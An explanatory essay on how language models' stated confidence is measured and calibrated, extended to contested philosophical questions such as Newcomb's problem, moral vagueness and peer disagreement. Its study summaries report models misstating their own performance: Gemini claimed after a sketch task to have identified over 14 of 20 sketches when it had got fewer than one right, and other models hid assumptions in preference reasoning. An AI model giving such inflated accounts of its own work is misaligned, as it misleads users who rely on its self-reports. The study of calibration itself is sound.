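# Calibration and overconfidence of language models on questions with no settled answer

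## What does calibration mean, and why is it hard to apply to questions with no settled answer?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can be asked to state how confident they are in an answer as a percentage. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Researchers check this against an answer key, an agreed record of the correct answers. But people also ask models contested questions, such as whether anyone has free will or what the rich owe the poor. These questions have no answer key, because informed people disagree about them and no accepted method settles them.

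Newcomb's problem is a compact example of a question with no settled answer. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first analysed it in print in 1969. A player may take only a closed box, B, or both B and an open box, A, which holds a thousand dollars. A predictor that is almost never wrong has already put a million dollars in B if it predicted that the player would take only B, and has left B empty if it predicted that the player would take both. The question is whether the player should take only B or both boxes.

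In Newcomb's problem, players who take only box B nearly always leave with a million dollars, which seems like a strong reason to do the same. The reason to take both boxes is that the million is already in B or it isn't, and either way the two boxes together hold a thousand dollars more than B alone. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39% chose both boxes and 31% chose B alone.

Suppose one model says flatly that the player should take B alone and states 95% confidence. A second model also recommends B alone, but first gives both arguments, notes that philosophers remain split, and states 60% confidence. Which model is better calibrated?

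### Scoring confidence against a key

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The first model reports a credence of 0.95 and the second a credence of 0.6. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so neither number is calibrated or miscalibrated by itself. A model that is right on 19 of every 20 questions where it states 95% is perfectly calibrated at that level, and the one miss doesn't count against it. To compare the two models, we would need many other answers from each at the same confidence, and we would need to know whether each answer was right.

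With the verdicts in hand, the usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and compare the share right in each bin with the mean confidence there. They then average the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to the number of answers in it:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\right|$$

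Here *N* is the number of answers, *n* the number in bin *m*, "acc" the share of those that are right and "conf" their mean confidence. If a model gives 50 answers at 90% confidence and gets 35 right, the share right in that bin is 0.70 and the gap is 0.20. If it gives 50 more at 60% and gets 30 right, the share right is 0.60 and there is no gap. Each bin holds half the answers, so the error is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. The formula ignores the direction of each gap, so many studies also report overconfidence, which is mean confidence minus the share right (here 0.75 − 0.65 = 0.10).

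The measured calibration error depends somewhat on where the bins begin and end. A worse problem is that an estimator can have a low error without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated 100,000 questions that ranged evenly from trivial to hopeless, so that about half of all answers were right. An estimator that always gave 0.5 had a calibration error of 0.00. Similarly, a model that answered "fifty-fifty" to every yes-or-no question in philosophy would be perfectly calibrated if half the claims were true, but its answers wouldn't help anyone tell which claims those were.

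The Brier score is harder to satisfy in this way. It is the mean squared distance between the stated confidence *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. In the simulation, the estimator that always gave 0.5 scored 0.25, while one that knew which answers were right scored zero.

The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its real credence. The proof is short. Let the real credence be *q* and the stated number *p*. By the forecaster's own lights the answer is right with probability *q*, so the expected score is

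$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)\,p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The last term is the same whatever the forecaster states. The first is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so overconfidence and underconfidence both worsen the expected score by the square of the difference between *p* and *q*. In the worked example, the 50 answers given at 90% confidence were right 70% of the time and scored 0.25 on average. They would have scored 0.21 if the model had stated 70%.

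### Three ways to read a model's confidence

To measure a model's calibration, researchers need a number for its confidence, which they can get in several ways. A language model produces text by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so if the answer is a letter from A to D, they can read off the probability of that letter. They can also ask the model how sure it is and take the number or phrase it writes, called its stated confidence. Or they can run the same question many times and count how often the same answer comes back, which gives the sampled confidence.

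These measures of confidence often disagree. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) compared them in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, using 685,000 responses from up to 20 open-weight models to science and mathematics questions. In many of the models, training to follow instructions had concentrated nearly all the token probability on a single letter, so the measured confidence was close to certainty whether the answer was right or wrong. The confidence levels that models stated clustered at a few high values and, in the instruction-trained models, did not correlate with accuracy. Only agreement across ten runs was well calibrated.

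In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, however, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found a strong positive relation between stated confidence and accuracy across 11 models, most of them larger than the ones Müller and colleagues used. For the three models where they could compare the two, stated confidence was usually a little better calibrated than token probability. They also point to a flaw in using token probability to measure confidence. Once a model's written reasoning has concluded "the answer should be C", the letter C is almost certain to follow, even if the reasoning was weak.

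Sampled confidence also has a weakness, since a model that makes the same mistake in every run will look certain. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten models to predict whether their own answers to factual questions would be right. The predictions followed accuracy on questions close to the training data, but in other subjects they followed only the consistency of the model's output. That is tolerable where consistent answers tend to be right, which one can check with an answer key. If a model picked B alone in all ten runs, that would show a stable tendency, which could come as easily from how common each opinion is in the training text as from how strong the reasons for it are.

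### How models do where the answers are known

Michael and colleagues fixed their plan of analysis in advance and then put six sets of questions to 11 models released in 2024 and 2025. On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. The average hides a good deal, because the models were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones:

| Test | Model | Stated confidence | Share right |
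|---|---|---|---|
| Law-school logic puzzles | GPT-4o | 86% | 36% |
| Law-school logic puzzles | GPT-o3 | 82% | 97% |
| School reading comprehension | GPT-o3 | 76% | 98% |
| Age at death, within 1 year | mean of all models | 34% | 10% |
| Age at death, within 20 years | mean of all models | 81% | 92% |

The first two rows show that difficulty depends on the model. GPT-4o did badly on the same puzzles that GPT-o3 solved with little trouble, yet the two stated nearly the same confidence. The last two rows come from LifeEval, a test built by Michael and colleagues. The model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses the age at death, and states how likely the guess is to fall within a given number of years. American actuarial tables supply the true probability, so the researchers could compare the model's stated probability with the true one, instead of with whether a single guess was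 right.

Psychologists have long seen the same hard-easy effect in people. Michael and colleagues favour an explanation that doesn't depend on vanity, in which confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. It changes less than accuracy does as difficulty changes, so it ends up too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. If this carried over to philosophy, we would expect models to be overconfident there, since contested questions are among the hardest, but that extrapolates from tests with answer keys. LifeEval is also limited because about 71% of responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed strong signs that the model had seen the actuarial tables in training. The hard-easy pattern remained when the researchers set suspect responses aside.

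Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* (2025) describes an experiment that compared chatbots with people. Both overestimated beforehand how well they would do on trivia, forecasts and a drawing game, but only the people lowered their estimates afterwards. Google's Gemini predicted it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had identified more than 14.

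Newer models do better on some tests. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest (best) Brier scores, both 0.103, about level with the 0.105 of a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Someone who guesses among four options and states 25% confidence can expect a score of 0.1875. Five models did worse than that, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

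A quarter of the questions in ConfidenceBench were about things only someone present could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. On these questions, the stronger models mostly stated 25% confidence, the figure for a pure guess, and were right more often than that. So current models can report ignorance when they plainly should. The kiosk did have a colour, though, which anyone there could have seen. Newcomb's problem is different because philosophers who know every detail of the set-up still disagree about the answer.

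Calibration errors remain large on very hard questions. When Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-level academic questions, first appeared, models got under 10% right with calibration errors above 80 points. By December 2026 the top entry on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard got 54.8% right with an error of 39 points, and the next got 46.5% with an error of 20. A model with the top entry's accuracy would get an error of 39 if it stated 94% confidence on every question. The early figures deserve less weight because the organisers admitted only questions that several leading models had failed, and a test made of models' past mistakes is bound to make those models look overconfident. It is less clear that this selection explains the later errors.

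A single summary figure can also hide poor calibration in one range of confidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question answering by AI agents, sorted the answers of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 into four bins by stated confidence. The top bin held 97 answers with a mean confidence of 94.5%, and 94.8% of them were right. The next bin held 20 answers with a mean confidence of 86.2%, but only 65% of them were right, though 20 answers is a small sample. The expected calibration error over all four bins still comes to under 0.05, because the well-calibrated top bin is so much larger. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol placed almost all its answers between 90 and 100, so its confidence scores give a user little help in judging which answers are more likely to be right.

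The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning at length before answering improves a model's confidence estimates. In ConfidenceBench, GPT-5 had a better Brier score at its standard and high reasoning settings (0.117 and 0.121) than at its low one (0.141). But *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports that on logic questions the calibration error of Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 0.341 before it worked out an answer to 0.472 afterwards, and its confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Writing out an argument apparently made the model more confident without making it a better judge of its own answer. This is worrying for philosophy, where a model can produce a fluent argument for almost any position.

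The known-answer study closest to contested questions concerns unsolved mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to prove or disprove. Its mean stated chance of success was 0.617 and the observed rate was 0.103, for a calibration error of 0.513. Part of that gap comes from selection, since choosing problems with high estimates favors those the model overestimated, but selection alone seems unlikely to explain a sixfold excess. Nobody knew the answers when the model gave its estimates, but the researchers could still score them because mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof.

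### The missing term

Philosophers don't agree on the answer to Newcomb's problem, so a model's calibration on it can't be calculated. The share right in a bin is the number of answers that match the key, divided by the number of answers in the bin. Nobody can say whether "take B alone" matches, so the numerator has no value, and neither does the gap between confidence and the share right. The Brier score can't be calculated either, because it needs a value for *y*. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of training models for self-consistency, argues that a model can't compute calibration by itself because, unlike the paper's other consistency checks, calibration needs an outside source of truth.

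Where a question has no settled answer, researchers could use the majority view of philosophers as the answer key, but the score would then measure how well a model predicts a survey. They could also measure calibration on factual questions and assume that it carries over. The results of Yax and colleagues are evidence against that assumption, because their models' tracking of consistency carried over to new subjects but their tracking of accuracy did not.

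Disagreement can show that a group is overconfident even without an answer key. If either answer to Newcomb's problem is correct, then at most 56% of the surveyed philosophers who chose a side (39 out of 70) chose the right one. If they had all been 95% confident, the group would have been overconfident by at least 39 points. But this calculation can't identify which philosophers were too confident, so it can't show whether a single model that states 95% is overconfident.

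Ordinary test procedures can discard expressions of uncertainty. In 54 cases, the models that Michael and colleagues tested replied with something like "maybe" or "I'm not sure". The researchers had no rule for scoring these replies and left them out. That was reasonable for trivia and logic puzzles, but such a reply may be the most fitting answer to a contested question.

Even when a question has no settled answer, a model's credences should be coherent, which is a weaker requirement than calibration. They should agree with the laws of probability and with one another. In Newcomb's problem, for example, a model can't consistently give 0.7 to the claim that taking only box B is rational and 0.5 to the claim that taking both is. Nor can it give 0.8 to a theory of rational choice that plainly requires taking both boxes, but only 0.3 to the claim that taking both is rational.

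A model's confidence should also change in response to a good new argument, but not in response to what the user evidently hopes to hear. It should stay the same when someone rewords the question. Xia and colleagues have shown that one can measure this kind of stability without knowing any correct answers, and that methods that do well on calibration can do badly on it.

Finally, the model should report its credence honestly, which is also harder to enforce without an answer key. Under the Brier score, a model does best on average by reporting its actual credence, but only because the report is eventually compared with an outcome. Without an outcome, a model that reports 0.95 when its credence is 0.6 receives no penalty, so training on these scores can't directly correct the exaggeration.

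One model could give its answer to Newcomb's problem a confidence of 0.95 and another could give 0.6, and both could meet all four criteria: the confidence could be coherent, supported by reasons, stable under rewording and sincere. To judge which number is more fitting, we have to ask what the doubt is supposed to be about.

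## What different reasons can there be for withholding a firm answer?

A person who won't say whether fish feel pain is usually uncertain. On the ordinary view, a trout on a hook either suffers or it doesn't, and we have no direct way to find out which. But biologists can study the trout's nerves and behaviour, and their findings should raise or lower our confidence that it suffers.

How much a well-off person must give to the poor is a different kind of question. Suppose that someone who earns $200,000 a year does wrong by giving nothing but has no duty to give away $150,000. We could know everything about this person's finances and the good each dollar would do, and still not find the exact dollar at which the duty ends. If no such dollar exists, the question involves indeterminacy, meaning that for some amounts, no fact settles whether the person must give that much.

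Philosophers' disagreement is the reason for caution about Newcomb's problem. It is evidence that a newcomer could easily choose wrongly, but it doesn't show that the question has no answer. Able mathematicians sometimes disagree about whether a proof works, even though that question has a correct answer.

### Borderline cases in ethics

The missing dollar is an example of moral vagueness. Schoenfield (2016), in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, describes Darryl, who is watching his two-year-old daughter in a park. He may look away for one second but not for five minutes, and it is unclear whether he may look away for 30 seconds, or for 31. Wen, a bioethicist at New York University, gives a case with higher stakes. Many people think it is permissible to kill one person to save a billion but not to save five, and for some numbers in between the answer seems vague.

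Philosophers disagree about where this vagueness comes from. Dougherty's *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics* describes three accounts. On the semantic account, our use of the word "wrong" has never settled whether it covers the borderline cases. On the metaphysical account, which Schoenfield defends, the moral facts themselves are indeterminate. On the epistemic account, or epistemicism, an exact boundary exists, but we can't know where it is. If epistemicism is right, the question about the last dollar is just a very hard case of uncertainty.

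*Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism* defends epistemicism against several recent objections, but the view implies that a single dollar can make the difference between doing one's duty and doing wrong. As Dougherty points out, someone who accepts this may have to conclude that the difference between permissible and impermissible acts matters less than it seemed to. The semantic account faces a different objection. Someone torn over how much to give would hardly expect a linguist's report on how people use the word "duty" to settle the question.

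Vagueness probably explains only a small part of moral disagreement. Dougherty's example is Cornelius, a one-year-old cat who is losing interest in string. People may differ at first over whether Cornelius is a kitten, but they soon agree that he is a borderline case. Philosophers who take a side on Newcomb's problem don't usually agree that it is a borderline case. Each side thinks the other has made a mistake. So a lasting dispute between people with definite opinions isn't by itself a sign of indeterminacy.

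### Credence when there may be no fact

A single probability can express ordinary uncertainty. Someone with a credence of 0.7 that fish feel pain should have a credence of 0.3 that they don't, and new evidence changes both. The two credences still add up to 1 when competent judges disagree. Learning of such disagreement should usually move an extreme credence towards the middle, though philosophers dispute how far.

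Indeterminacy is harder to fit into this scheme. A person can have a credence of 0.5 both that the earner must give at least $20,000 and that a coin will land heads, even though the coin will land one way or the other and the moral question may have no answer. The philosopher Hartry Field proposed in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* (2000) that credences in a claim and its negation may add up to less than 1, with the shortfall measuring how far the person regards the claim as indeterminate.

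Field starts with an ordinary probability function *P*, which he treats only as a device for the construction. A person's actual credence *Q* in a claim *A* is the probability that *A* is determinately true:

$$Q(A) = P(\text{determinately } A)$$

A claim is determinately true, determinately false or neither, so

$$Q(A) + Q(\text{not-}A) = 1 - P(A \text{ is indeterminate})$$

Suppose *P* assigns 0.3 to the earner determinately having a duty to give at least $20,000, 0.2 to the earner determinately having no such duty, and 0.5 to the case being borderline. The person then has a credence of 0.3 that the earner must give that much and 0.2 that the earner need not. They still have a credence of 1 that the earner either must or need not, because Field keeps classical logic, in which "*A* or not-*A*" is always true. If the person is sure that a question has a determinate answer, their credences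 in *A* and not-*A* add up to 1 and the ordinary laws of probability apply.

Field's laws relax the demand for coherence by allowing credences in a claim and its negation to sum to less than 1, though not to more. Credences of 0.3 and 0.2 therefore satisfy his laws but break the ordinary laws of probability, while credences of 0.7 and 0.5 break both.

Field's proposal has the awkward consequence that someone who is certain a claim is indeterminate must give both the claim and its negation a credence of zero. Santorio and Williams (2022), in *Indeterminacy and Triviality*, show that this is hard to avoid. They start from a principle that many theories support, that anyone certain of *A* should be certain that *A* is determinately true. By this principle, a person who learns *A*, and so becomes certain of it, also becomes certain that *A* is determinately true. "Determinately *A*" therefore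 has a credence of 1 given *A*, so before the person learned *A*, its credence can't have been lower than that of *A*. If the person was sure at that point that *A* was indeterminate, "determinately *A*" had a credence of zero, and so *A* must have had zero too.

Santorio and Williams find this result implausible as a general rule. Some philosophers hold that claims about the future are indeterminate until the time comes. A traveller who accepted that view would have to give zero credence to catching this afternoon's train, which would make it hard to plan the day. The objection also has some force in ethics. Someone who is sure that a $20,000 gift is a borderline duty may still think it safer to give the money, which is hard to explain if their credence in the duty is zero. For chatbots, most users would take "0%" as a firm denial, so a model that followed Field would have to report both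 numbers.

Another option is to represent the doubt as a range. Field's two numbers give a range from *Q*(*A*), here 0.3, to 1 − *Q*(not-*A*), here 0.8. Imprecise credence, an approach associated with the philosopher Isaac Levi, uses ranges more widely. It represents a person's opinion by a set of probability functions instead of one, and the range runs from the lowest probability that any of them assigns to the claim to the highest.

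The trouble is that a range doesn't reveal the reason for the doubt. A person who knows little about fish might have a range from 0.2 to 0.8 for fish pain, simply for want of evidence, and it would look much like the range for the moral question. Field considers this worry and answers that the two kinds of doubt still differ in structure. His credences obey a law that the lower ends of Levi's ranges can break:

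$$Q(A \text{ or } B) \ge Q(A) + Q(B) - Q(A \text{ and } B)$$

To adapt his example, let *A* be the claim that a fair coin lands heads, and let *B* be the claim that it lands heads if and only if fish feel pain. Each has a probability of 0.5. Both are true if the coin lands heads and fish feel pain, and the lower end of the probability for that outcome is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Field's law would therefore require a probability of at least 0.9 for "*A* or *B*". But the lower end for "*A* or *B*" is 0.6, because both claims are false if the coin lands tails and fish feel pain, which could have a probability as high as 0.4.

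That answers the formal worry, but it wouldn't help a user who sees only "20% to 80%". The ends of the range are also hard to justify, because anyone who can't defend 0.5 as the right credence probably can't defend 0.2 and 0.8 well either.

### What "70% confident" could mean if there are no moral facts

Expressivists hold that "lying is wrong" expresses an attitude such as disapproval, and they explain its meaning without appealing to moral facts. This raises the question of what it could mean to be 70% confident that lying is wrong.

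Being 70% confident that lying is wrong is different from disapproving of lying at 70% strength. A person may be quite certain that a white lie is slightly wrong, and much less certain that eating meat is wrong, while thinking that if it is wrong, it is very wrong. Gamester (2025), in *Expressivism and Moral Vagueness*, accepts that moral uncertainty is a problem for expressivists, but describes how they usually explain the thought "I might be mistaken" as the thought that one might judge differently if better informed or more coherent. "70% confident" could then mean that there is a 70% chance that the speaker would still disapprove of lying after learning more and thinking better. This would make moral confidence a forecast of the speaker's own future judgement, which we could partly test by giving the speaker more facts and arguments.

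Gamester also separates uncertainty from vagueness. Someone who doesn't know how much cash is in their wallet doesn't think the amount is vague, since counting it would settle the matter. He suggests that, for an expressivist, a moral question is indeterminate if no inquiry would resolve it. If a person expects their attitude to the last dollar to stay unsettled however much they learn, there is no final judgement to forecast, so 70% isn't a fitting answer.

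Relativists hold that a moral claim is true only relative to a standpoint, such as the values of a person or a culture. On this view, "70% confident" is incomplete until we know whose standpoint the speaker means. It could mean that the speaker isn't sure what their own values imply about a difficult case, which is ordinary uncertainty. It could also be an estimate that 70% of standpoints support the claim, but that describes how common the view is. The ambiguity is worse for a language model, which learned from people with many standpoints and may not answer from the same one each time.

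### What each kind of doubt calls for

A person can withhold an answer for reasons other than doubt. A teacher may be 95% confident that eating meat is wrong and still give a class only the arguments, because the teacher wants the pupils to make up their own minds. This is neutrality, a policy of not sharing a view one has. Neutrality doesn't change how confident the speaker is, so a chatbot's remark that "people disagree about this" is weak evidence that its confidence is low. The teacher can honestly decline to give a view, but would be telling the class something false by saying "I'm not sure".

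The right response to doubt depends on its source. Uncertainty about whether fish feel pain calls for more evidence. Disagreement calls for weighing other people's views by how much they know and whether they reached those views independently. If no fact settles a question, more research won't settle it either, and someone has to choose. For example, a charity that wants its donors to know when they have done enough can ask for 10% of income. It could just as reasonably ask for 9% or 11%, though asking for 0% would be unreasonable.

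Field's mathematical example is the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the size of the set of real numbers. The usual axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute it. A mathematician whose credences in the hypothesis and its negation add to 1 may ask which is true and look for evidence. One who thinks the hypothesis is indeterminate will consider talk of evidence misguided and think both options are worth developing.

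It can be hard to tell which response a philosophical question needs. In the forum post *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Wei Dai (2023) asks why so few people work on how philosophy ought to proceed, when AI systems may soon do much of it. Another forum member suggested to Dai that the problem may be easier than it looks, because Dai may be treating indecision between incompatible ways of reasoning as uncertainty about a question with an objective answer. The two can feel the same, but a person who is undecided between ways of reasoning has to pick one, and waiting for evidence won't help.

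In the discussion under the post, Dai grants that there may be no correct way to do philosophy and wishes more people would study that possibility. But Dai also cites the popularity of taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem as a sign that people do philosophy badly, which assumes that taking both is a mistake. If the other forum member's diagnosis applied to Newcomb's problem, the two camps would be following different standards of rational choice, and neither might be making a mistake. Neither Dai's position nor the other member's is obviously right, so a careful model might express uncertainty about whether the question has an answer.

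A single percentage can't express doubt about whether a question has an answer. Suppose a model thinks there is a 50% chance that any fact settles which choice is rational, and that if one does, it is 60% likely to favour taking B alone. The model could report 60%, its credence assuming there is an answer. Following Field, it would instead report 30% for B alone and 20% for both boxes. A user who saw only "60%" wouldn't know that the model doubted whether there was an answer.

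### A test with questions that have no determinate answer

Sometimes it can be proved that a question has no answer given the information supplied, and researchers can test whether a model recognizes this. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested four models released in 2025: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. In the main tests, they gave the models people's rankings of 50 to 200 items and asked matched questions, only some of which had an answer that followed from the ranking. When a question had no answer, a response counted as correct only if it indicated that the matter was undetermined. Each model answered each type of question 30 times.

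The clearest failure came when the models compared bundles of items. Suppose we know only that someone ranks pizza first, sushi second, burgers third and salad fourth. If combining dishes doesn't change how much they like each one, they should prefer pizza and burgers to sushi and salad, because they prefer pizza to sushi and burgers to salad. But we can't tell whether they would prefer pizza and salad to sushi and burgers, because the ranking doesn't show how much more they like one dish than another.

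When one bundle was better item by item, the models answered correctly every time in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and ranking type, and 85% of the time in the other. When neither bundle was better in this way, the models recognised this in at most 20% of cases in any combination, and in seven of the 12 they never did. In much of this test, the prompt explicitly allowed "Can't decide" as an answer.

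The models relied on a hidden assumption. In at least 80% of responses in every combination, they chose the bundle that contained the single best item, as if no amount of lesser goods could make up for it. They did this even when the best item was alone in its bundle and the other bundle held 20 items. No model described this rule as an assumption in more than 17% of its responses. When the models could write and run code, they built their assumptions into the programs and got all of these comparisons wrong.

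In another test, Hosseini and colleagues supplied 150 pairwise preferences among 100 items and asked which of two items came out ahead. An answer follows only if a chain of preferences links the two. The researchers put the question first in an open form and then as a multiple-choice question with an option for "not enough information". The table shows the share of correct responses:

| Model | No answer follows, open form | No answer follows, with option | An answer follows, open form | An answer follows, with option |
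|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 100% | 17% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 23% | 10% |

The explicit "not enough information" option removed every error on the questions without an answer, but it also led Claude to choose that option on many questions that did have one. Only Gemini improved on the unanswerable questions without doing worse on the answerable ones. GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B did well in the first column because they tended to stop searching early and declare the two items incomparable, even when a chain existed.

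Claude and Gemini used several methods to produce an answer when none followed. In 87% of its cases, Claude compared how many other items each of the two beat or lost to. Gemini did this in 30% of its cases, and in another 30% it assumed the user had made a typing error. In the remaining 40%, it acknowledged that no chain linked the items but picked one anyway.

Most of these questions are more like the one about fish pain than the one about the missing dollar. The diner presumably prefers one of the meals, and we could find out which by asking. A question about ties comes closest to indeterminacy. If someone ranks several items equally and the cut-off for their top choices falls among them, nothing determines which of the tied items make the list. When Hosseini and colleagues asked whether one of the tied items belonged on the list, with "uncertain" as a possible answer, GPT-5.2 chose that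 option 63% of the time, Claude 40%, GPT-OSS-120B 30% and Gemini never.

These results don't carry over directly to ethics, where no agreed procedure shows that a question lacks an answer. Newer models may also do better. But the hidden rule about bundles suggests a similar risk in moral advice. A model that has to weigh a promise to a friend against a larger benefit to strangers could treat the promise as decisive and present its choice between standards as a finding.

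## How confident should an AI be when expert philosophers keep disagreeing?

One way to check a model's verdict on a contested question is to compare it with the verdicts of people who have studied the question for years. In philosophy those people rarely agree. The fullest record of their views is *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by Bourget and Chalmers. They invited 7,685 philosophers, most of them at universities in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 completed the survey, which had 100 questions. Everyone received 40 main questions. Each of the other 60 went to a random sixth of the respondents, though anyone who wished could answer more. Respondents could accept an answer or merely lean towards it, endorse several answers, or choose something else, such as agnosticism. The table shows the share who accepted or leaned towards each answer:

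| Question | Most popular answer | Main rivals | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes: 39% | Take only B: 31% | 30% |
| Free will | Compatible with determinism: 59% | Exists but isn't compatible: 19%; doesn't exist: 11% | 11% |
| Moral realism (there are moral facts) | True: 62% | False: 26% | 12% |
| Is the mind physical? | Yes: 52% | No: 32% | 16% |
| Does God exist? | No: 67% | Yes: 19% | 14% |
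| Eating animals | Meat is permissible: 48% | Only products such as milk: 26%; neither: 18% | 10% |

These figures leave out people who skipped a question or didn't know the issue well enough to answer. About 40% of respondents were left out for Newcomb's problem, so only 23% of the whole group chose both boxes and 19% chose box B alone. Philosophers also disagree about whether some questions have answers. For example, 38% said the continuum hypothesis has a determinate truth value, and 29% said it doesn't.

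Philosophers' views changed little between 2009 and 2020. Bourget and Chalmers compared the results of their first survey, in 2009, with the 2020 answers from about 100 similar departments. On Newcomb's problem, support for taking both boxes went from 31.4% to 31.2%, and support for taking only box B went from 21.3% to 20.1% (these shares count people who skipped the question). The largest swing on any question, measured against the other answers to it, was 7.5 percentage points, away from the view that the standards for knowing something are the same in every context. Among people who took both surveys, most swings were under 2 points. Some people may have changed their minds in opposite directions, which would cancel out in these totals, but there is little sign that the field is converging.

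### Should we move towards people who judge as well as we do?

An epistemic peer is, roughly, someone who is as good as you at judging the question. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that you should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as your own. He counts someone as your peer if, before thinking the question through, you would expect them to be as likely as you to be right if you disagreed.

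Elga's main argument concerns you and a friend watching a long series of horse races. You start out thinking that your friend judges finishes as well as you do. Suppose that whenever you disagree, you may be 70% confident that you are right. After 100 disagreements, without hearing any official results, you would expect to have been right about 70 times and your friend about 30. You would have become sure that you were the better judge merely because your friend kept disagreeing with you. That is absurd, so 70% must have been too high.

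Elga argues that the equal weight view does not require people to give up nearly all their opinions on politics, ethics and philosophy, as it may seem to, because we seldom regard our opponents on such matters as peers. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, but also about whether humans have souls and whether rights are central to ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related issues, so she expects Beth to be wrong about abortion too. If Ann tried to set aside her views on all these issues, too little of her outlook would remain to determine how reliable she would find Beth.

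This reply lets Ann keep her convictions, but it implies that she should defer most to people who already agree with her, and that Beth may discount Ann on the same grounds. Elga accepts this and points out that, on his view, most people should still defer much more than they do. The reply also seems weaker for Newcomb's problem, because people on the two sides probably share enough of their views on probability and choice to regard one another as peers.

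Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, reaches a similar conclusion using the example of splitting a restaurant bill. Two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic calculate each diner's share, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Each should think the two answers are about equally likely to be right. To conclude that the other made the mistake, either friend needs a reason that doesn't depend on the disputed sum, such as that the other has drunk more wine.

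Christensen applies the same reasoning to Newcomb's problem. Thomas Kelly had imagined two worlds with the same arguments about the problem. In one, opinion is evenly split, and in the other, everyone favours taking only box B. Kelly thought a student should be equally confident in either world, since the arguments are the same. But Christensen thinks a student in the divided world who favours taking only box B has evidence of having weighed the arguments badly, and so should be less confident than one in the other world.

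Kelly held in that earlier work that people who have judged the evidence correctly may stand firm. This is appealing because, if the evidence supports your answer and your friend has misread it, your friend is the one who should change, and meeting halfway would only make your belief worse. But Christensen argues that if 17 arithmetic whizzes at the table all get $45, an ordinary diner who got $43 would be irrational to stay just as sure of it, even if $43 is correct. The diner can't tell, by thinking harder, that this is one of the rare times when the whizzes are wrong.

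In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly came to agree that disagreement should usually lower a person's confidence at least somewhat. In his example, a mathematician finds a sound proof of a famous conjecture, but one colleague after another independently judges it flawed. Kelly thinks she should become less confident, even though her proof is correct.

Kelly still rejects equal weight. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.2 in some claim, which is the credence you have, while a peer has misread the evidence and has a credence of 0.8. Under equal weight, you should both adopt 0.5, just as you should if you were the one who had misread the evidence. Equal weight can also make unfounded beliefs count as reasonable. If the evidence supports only 0.3, but two peers have carelessly arrived at 0.7 and 0.9, then 0.8 becomes the reasonable credence for both once they learn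 of each other's credence. On Kelly's "total evidence" view, what you should believe depends on both the original evidence and what others concluded from it.

The total evidence view is hard to apply, because someone who has misread the evidence will usually think it supports their side and will give their own view the same extra weight as someone who has read it correctly. Kelly grants that we can't always tell whether we have reasoned well, but he holds that good reasoning still affects what it is rational to believe. Even if he is right, his view may give little guidance to someone in the middle of a dispute. It also comes close to the equal weight view as the number of independent peers grows, because their opinions eventually outweigh the original arguments.

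Another defence of standing firm is that the same evidence can make more than one credence reasonable. In the 2020 survey, 70% of philosophers accepted that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree, and 19% denied it. Kelly argues that the equal weight view depends on denying it. If one person has a credence of 0.7 and another has a slightly lower one, and both are reasonable, it is hard to see why either person should have to change theirs.

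Christensen doubts that, when much is at stake, people can keep their own level of confidence while accepting that a different level is just as reasonable. He imagines a doctor who is 65% confident in a diagnosis that calls for an excruciating treatment, while an equally able colleague is only 35% confident. The doctor can hardly order the treatment while admitting that the colleague's figure is just as reasonable. Allowing more than one reasonable level of confidence could excuse small differences between two models' credences, but not the difference between 95% and 5%.

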